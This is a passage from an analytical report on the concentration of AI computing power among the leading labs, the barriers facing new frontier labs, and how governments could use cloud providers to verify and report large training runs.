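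Huawei also shows that a large company's custom chip program can turn into a merchant business. It uses Ascend chips in its own cloud and sells them to other Chinese companies. Those chips now come mainly from Chinese factories, so they don't compete with TPUs or Trainium for TSMC's wafers.

### The leading labs' share of the world's computing power

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five labs with the most computing power probably used less than half of the worldwide total in operation at the end of 2025. It put OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%, and the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15% to 20%. The rest probably went to recommendation systems, smaller language model developers, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Epoch AI had no good estimate for Amazon's and Microsoft's in-house labs and left them out.

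The two leading labs were growing faster than the total. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple illustration: they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share after t years is then

share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after about five. It would pass 100% within six years, so the trend has to change before then.

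Later figures suggest a slightly faster shift in computing power toward Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI found that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the world's stock may soon be growing less than threefold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the two labs' combined computing power grew 3.5-fold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double in about two years. But spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, particularly in a quarter when Anthropic paid high prices for half its capacity.

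The labs can afford this for now. Epoch AI (2026) calculated that their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They also have customers waiting, since demand for AI output seems to be growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, according to an analysis in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Much of the remaining capacity is under long contracts or serves profitable uses, such as choosing advertisements, so taking it over could become expensive. Once the labs used most of the world's chips, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling it every year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That seems unlikely unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

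#### Many landlords, two tenants

The use of computing power can become more concentrated even as ownership spreads. Suppose ten companies each own a tenth of the world's chips, and each rents 40% of its fleet to the same two labs, split equally between them. The HHI for owners is 1,000, lower than at the end of 2025. Each lab uses 20% of the world's computing power, so together they add 800 to the HHI for users. At the end of 2025, the five leading labs together added about 325.

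Epoch AI's list of large data centers, which includes sites under construction, already looks somewhat like this. The sites OpenAI uses belong to Microsoft, Oracle, SoftBank and G42, an Emirati company. The sites Anthropic uses belong to Amazon, SpaceX and Fluidstack. The two tenants therefore have seven landlords, and an index of ownership would show less concentration with each new landlord, even if the tenants stayed the same.

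Selling custom chips doesn't necessarily increase the number of organizations that can train at the frontier. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter and equal to more than half of the TPU computing power that Google owned at the end of 2025. But if most of the TPUs that leave Google's control keep going to Anthropic, these sales will mainly add computing power to a company that is already one of the two largest users.

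### The next entrant

All this matters most to a company that wants to become a frontier lab. An entrant that had learned enough from others to skip most experiments might need only one large run, at $1.1 billion. But in a shortage, cloud providers prefer customers who sign for years, and renting the same 234,000 H100s for five years at $2 an hour costs about $20 billion. Even if the entrant could afford the run itself, it would have to find paying customers for its model quickly, or rent out most of the chips, to avoid bankruptcy.

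Building a data center isn't easier. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, which is less than Huang's $50–60 billion but still more than any startup could pay with its own money. Anthropic overcame this obstacle with the loans that Google and Broadcom backed. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion when it announced its building program, which could suggest that an entrant can do the same, though even that is a great deal of revenue for a new company.

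An entrant therefore needs a sponsor, and a larger custom share could increase the number of potential sponsors. Each company with a chip to sell wants well-known labs to use it, as AMD's deal with OpenAI shows. In 2025, Alphabet and Nvidia both invested in Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Google Cloud agreed to supply it with TPUs. For entrants, this is probably the best case for the dispersal claim. But sponsors will tend to back founders who are already famous. An unknown team turned down by one chip owner can try another, but if nobody backs it, it is no better off than when Nvidia was the only option.

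If the custom chips stay captive, an entrant can still rent them, but it would pay far more per chip than Anthropic does to adapt its software. The entrant would probably choose GPUs and compete for the remaining supply.

### What governments could ask of clouds

Governments can ask the labs about large training runs, but they may also want someone else to check the answers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies providing computing power act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. These providers would protect models and infrastructure from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what customers do, and cut off customers who break the rules.

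A cloud provider can do some of this without reading a customer's data, because it knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long. Suppose a reporting rule applies to training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A customer with 10,000 H100s for 30 days can do at most about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, even at full 8-bit speed, so the provider can rule out a reportable run. A customer with 234,000 H100s for 100 days could easily exceed the threshold. The provider can't tell from the chip count alone whether the customer is training one large model or answering queries, so it would need to ask the customer or measure how much data the chips exchange.

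In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a powerful model. A year later, President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the proposal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but places its duties on developers, not cloud providers.

The number of training runs to check is still manageable. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, but more than 200 by the start of 2030.

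#### Fewer owners

If the hyperscalers keep their custom chips rather than selling them, and their share of ownership grows, a government has only a handful of companies to deal with. These companies have large compliance departments and already measure every customer's usage. People who worry about the four companies' power tend to overlook this advantage of concentration.

There is no independent intermediary in the cases where a government might most want one. When Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's TPUs, the company that would report the run is also the developer. The same is true of Meta and SpaceX. When Anthropic trains on TPUs in Google's cloud, Google is a separate company that could check the run, but it is also a competitor, and it would learn from the verification when Anthropic was training and at what scale. The FTC's staff worried about cloud partners having this kind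 of information even without a legal duty to collect it. A government could reduce the problem by having cloud providers send the records to a regulator and barring the providers' model teams from seeing them.

#### More owners

If chip owners sold widely, more companies would have to report. Some would be young neoclouds with few staff for the task, and some would be in other countries. A lab could also spread its experiments over several providers so that none of them sees the total, though a single training run is harder to split up.

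When a large lab leaves the cloud, a rule written for "cloud providers" might not cover the computing it uses. In Anthropic's TPU deal, a financing vehicle owns the racks and Fluidstack provides the capacity, so the rule might apply to Fluidstack or to nobody. A government could instead ask Google, Broadcom and Nvidia where they delivered their chips, but it wouldn't learn how the chips are used.

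The executive order that Trump revoked had a second reporting duty that avoided some of these difficulties. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they rented it out. About 50,000 H100s reach that speed at their 8-bit peak. Under the assumptions used for Grok 4, a cluster of that size can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little under 100 days.
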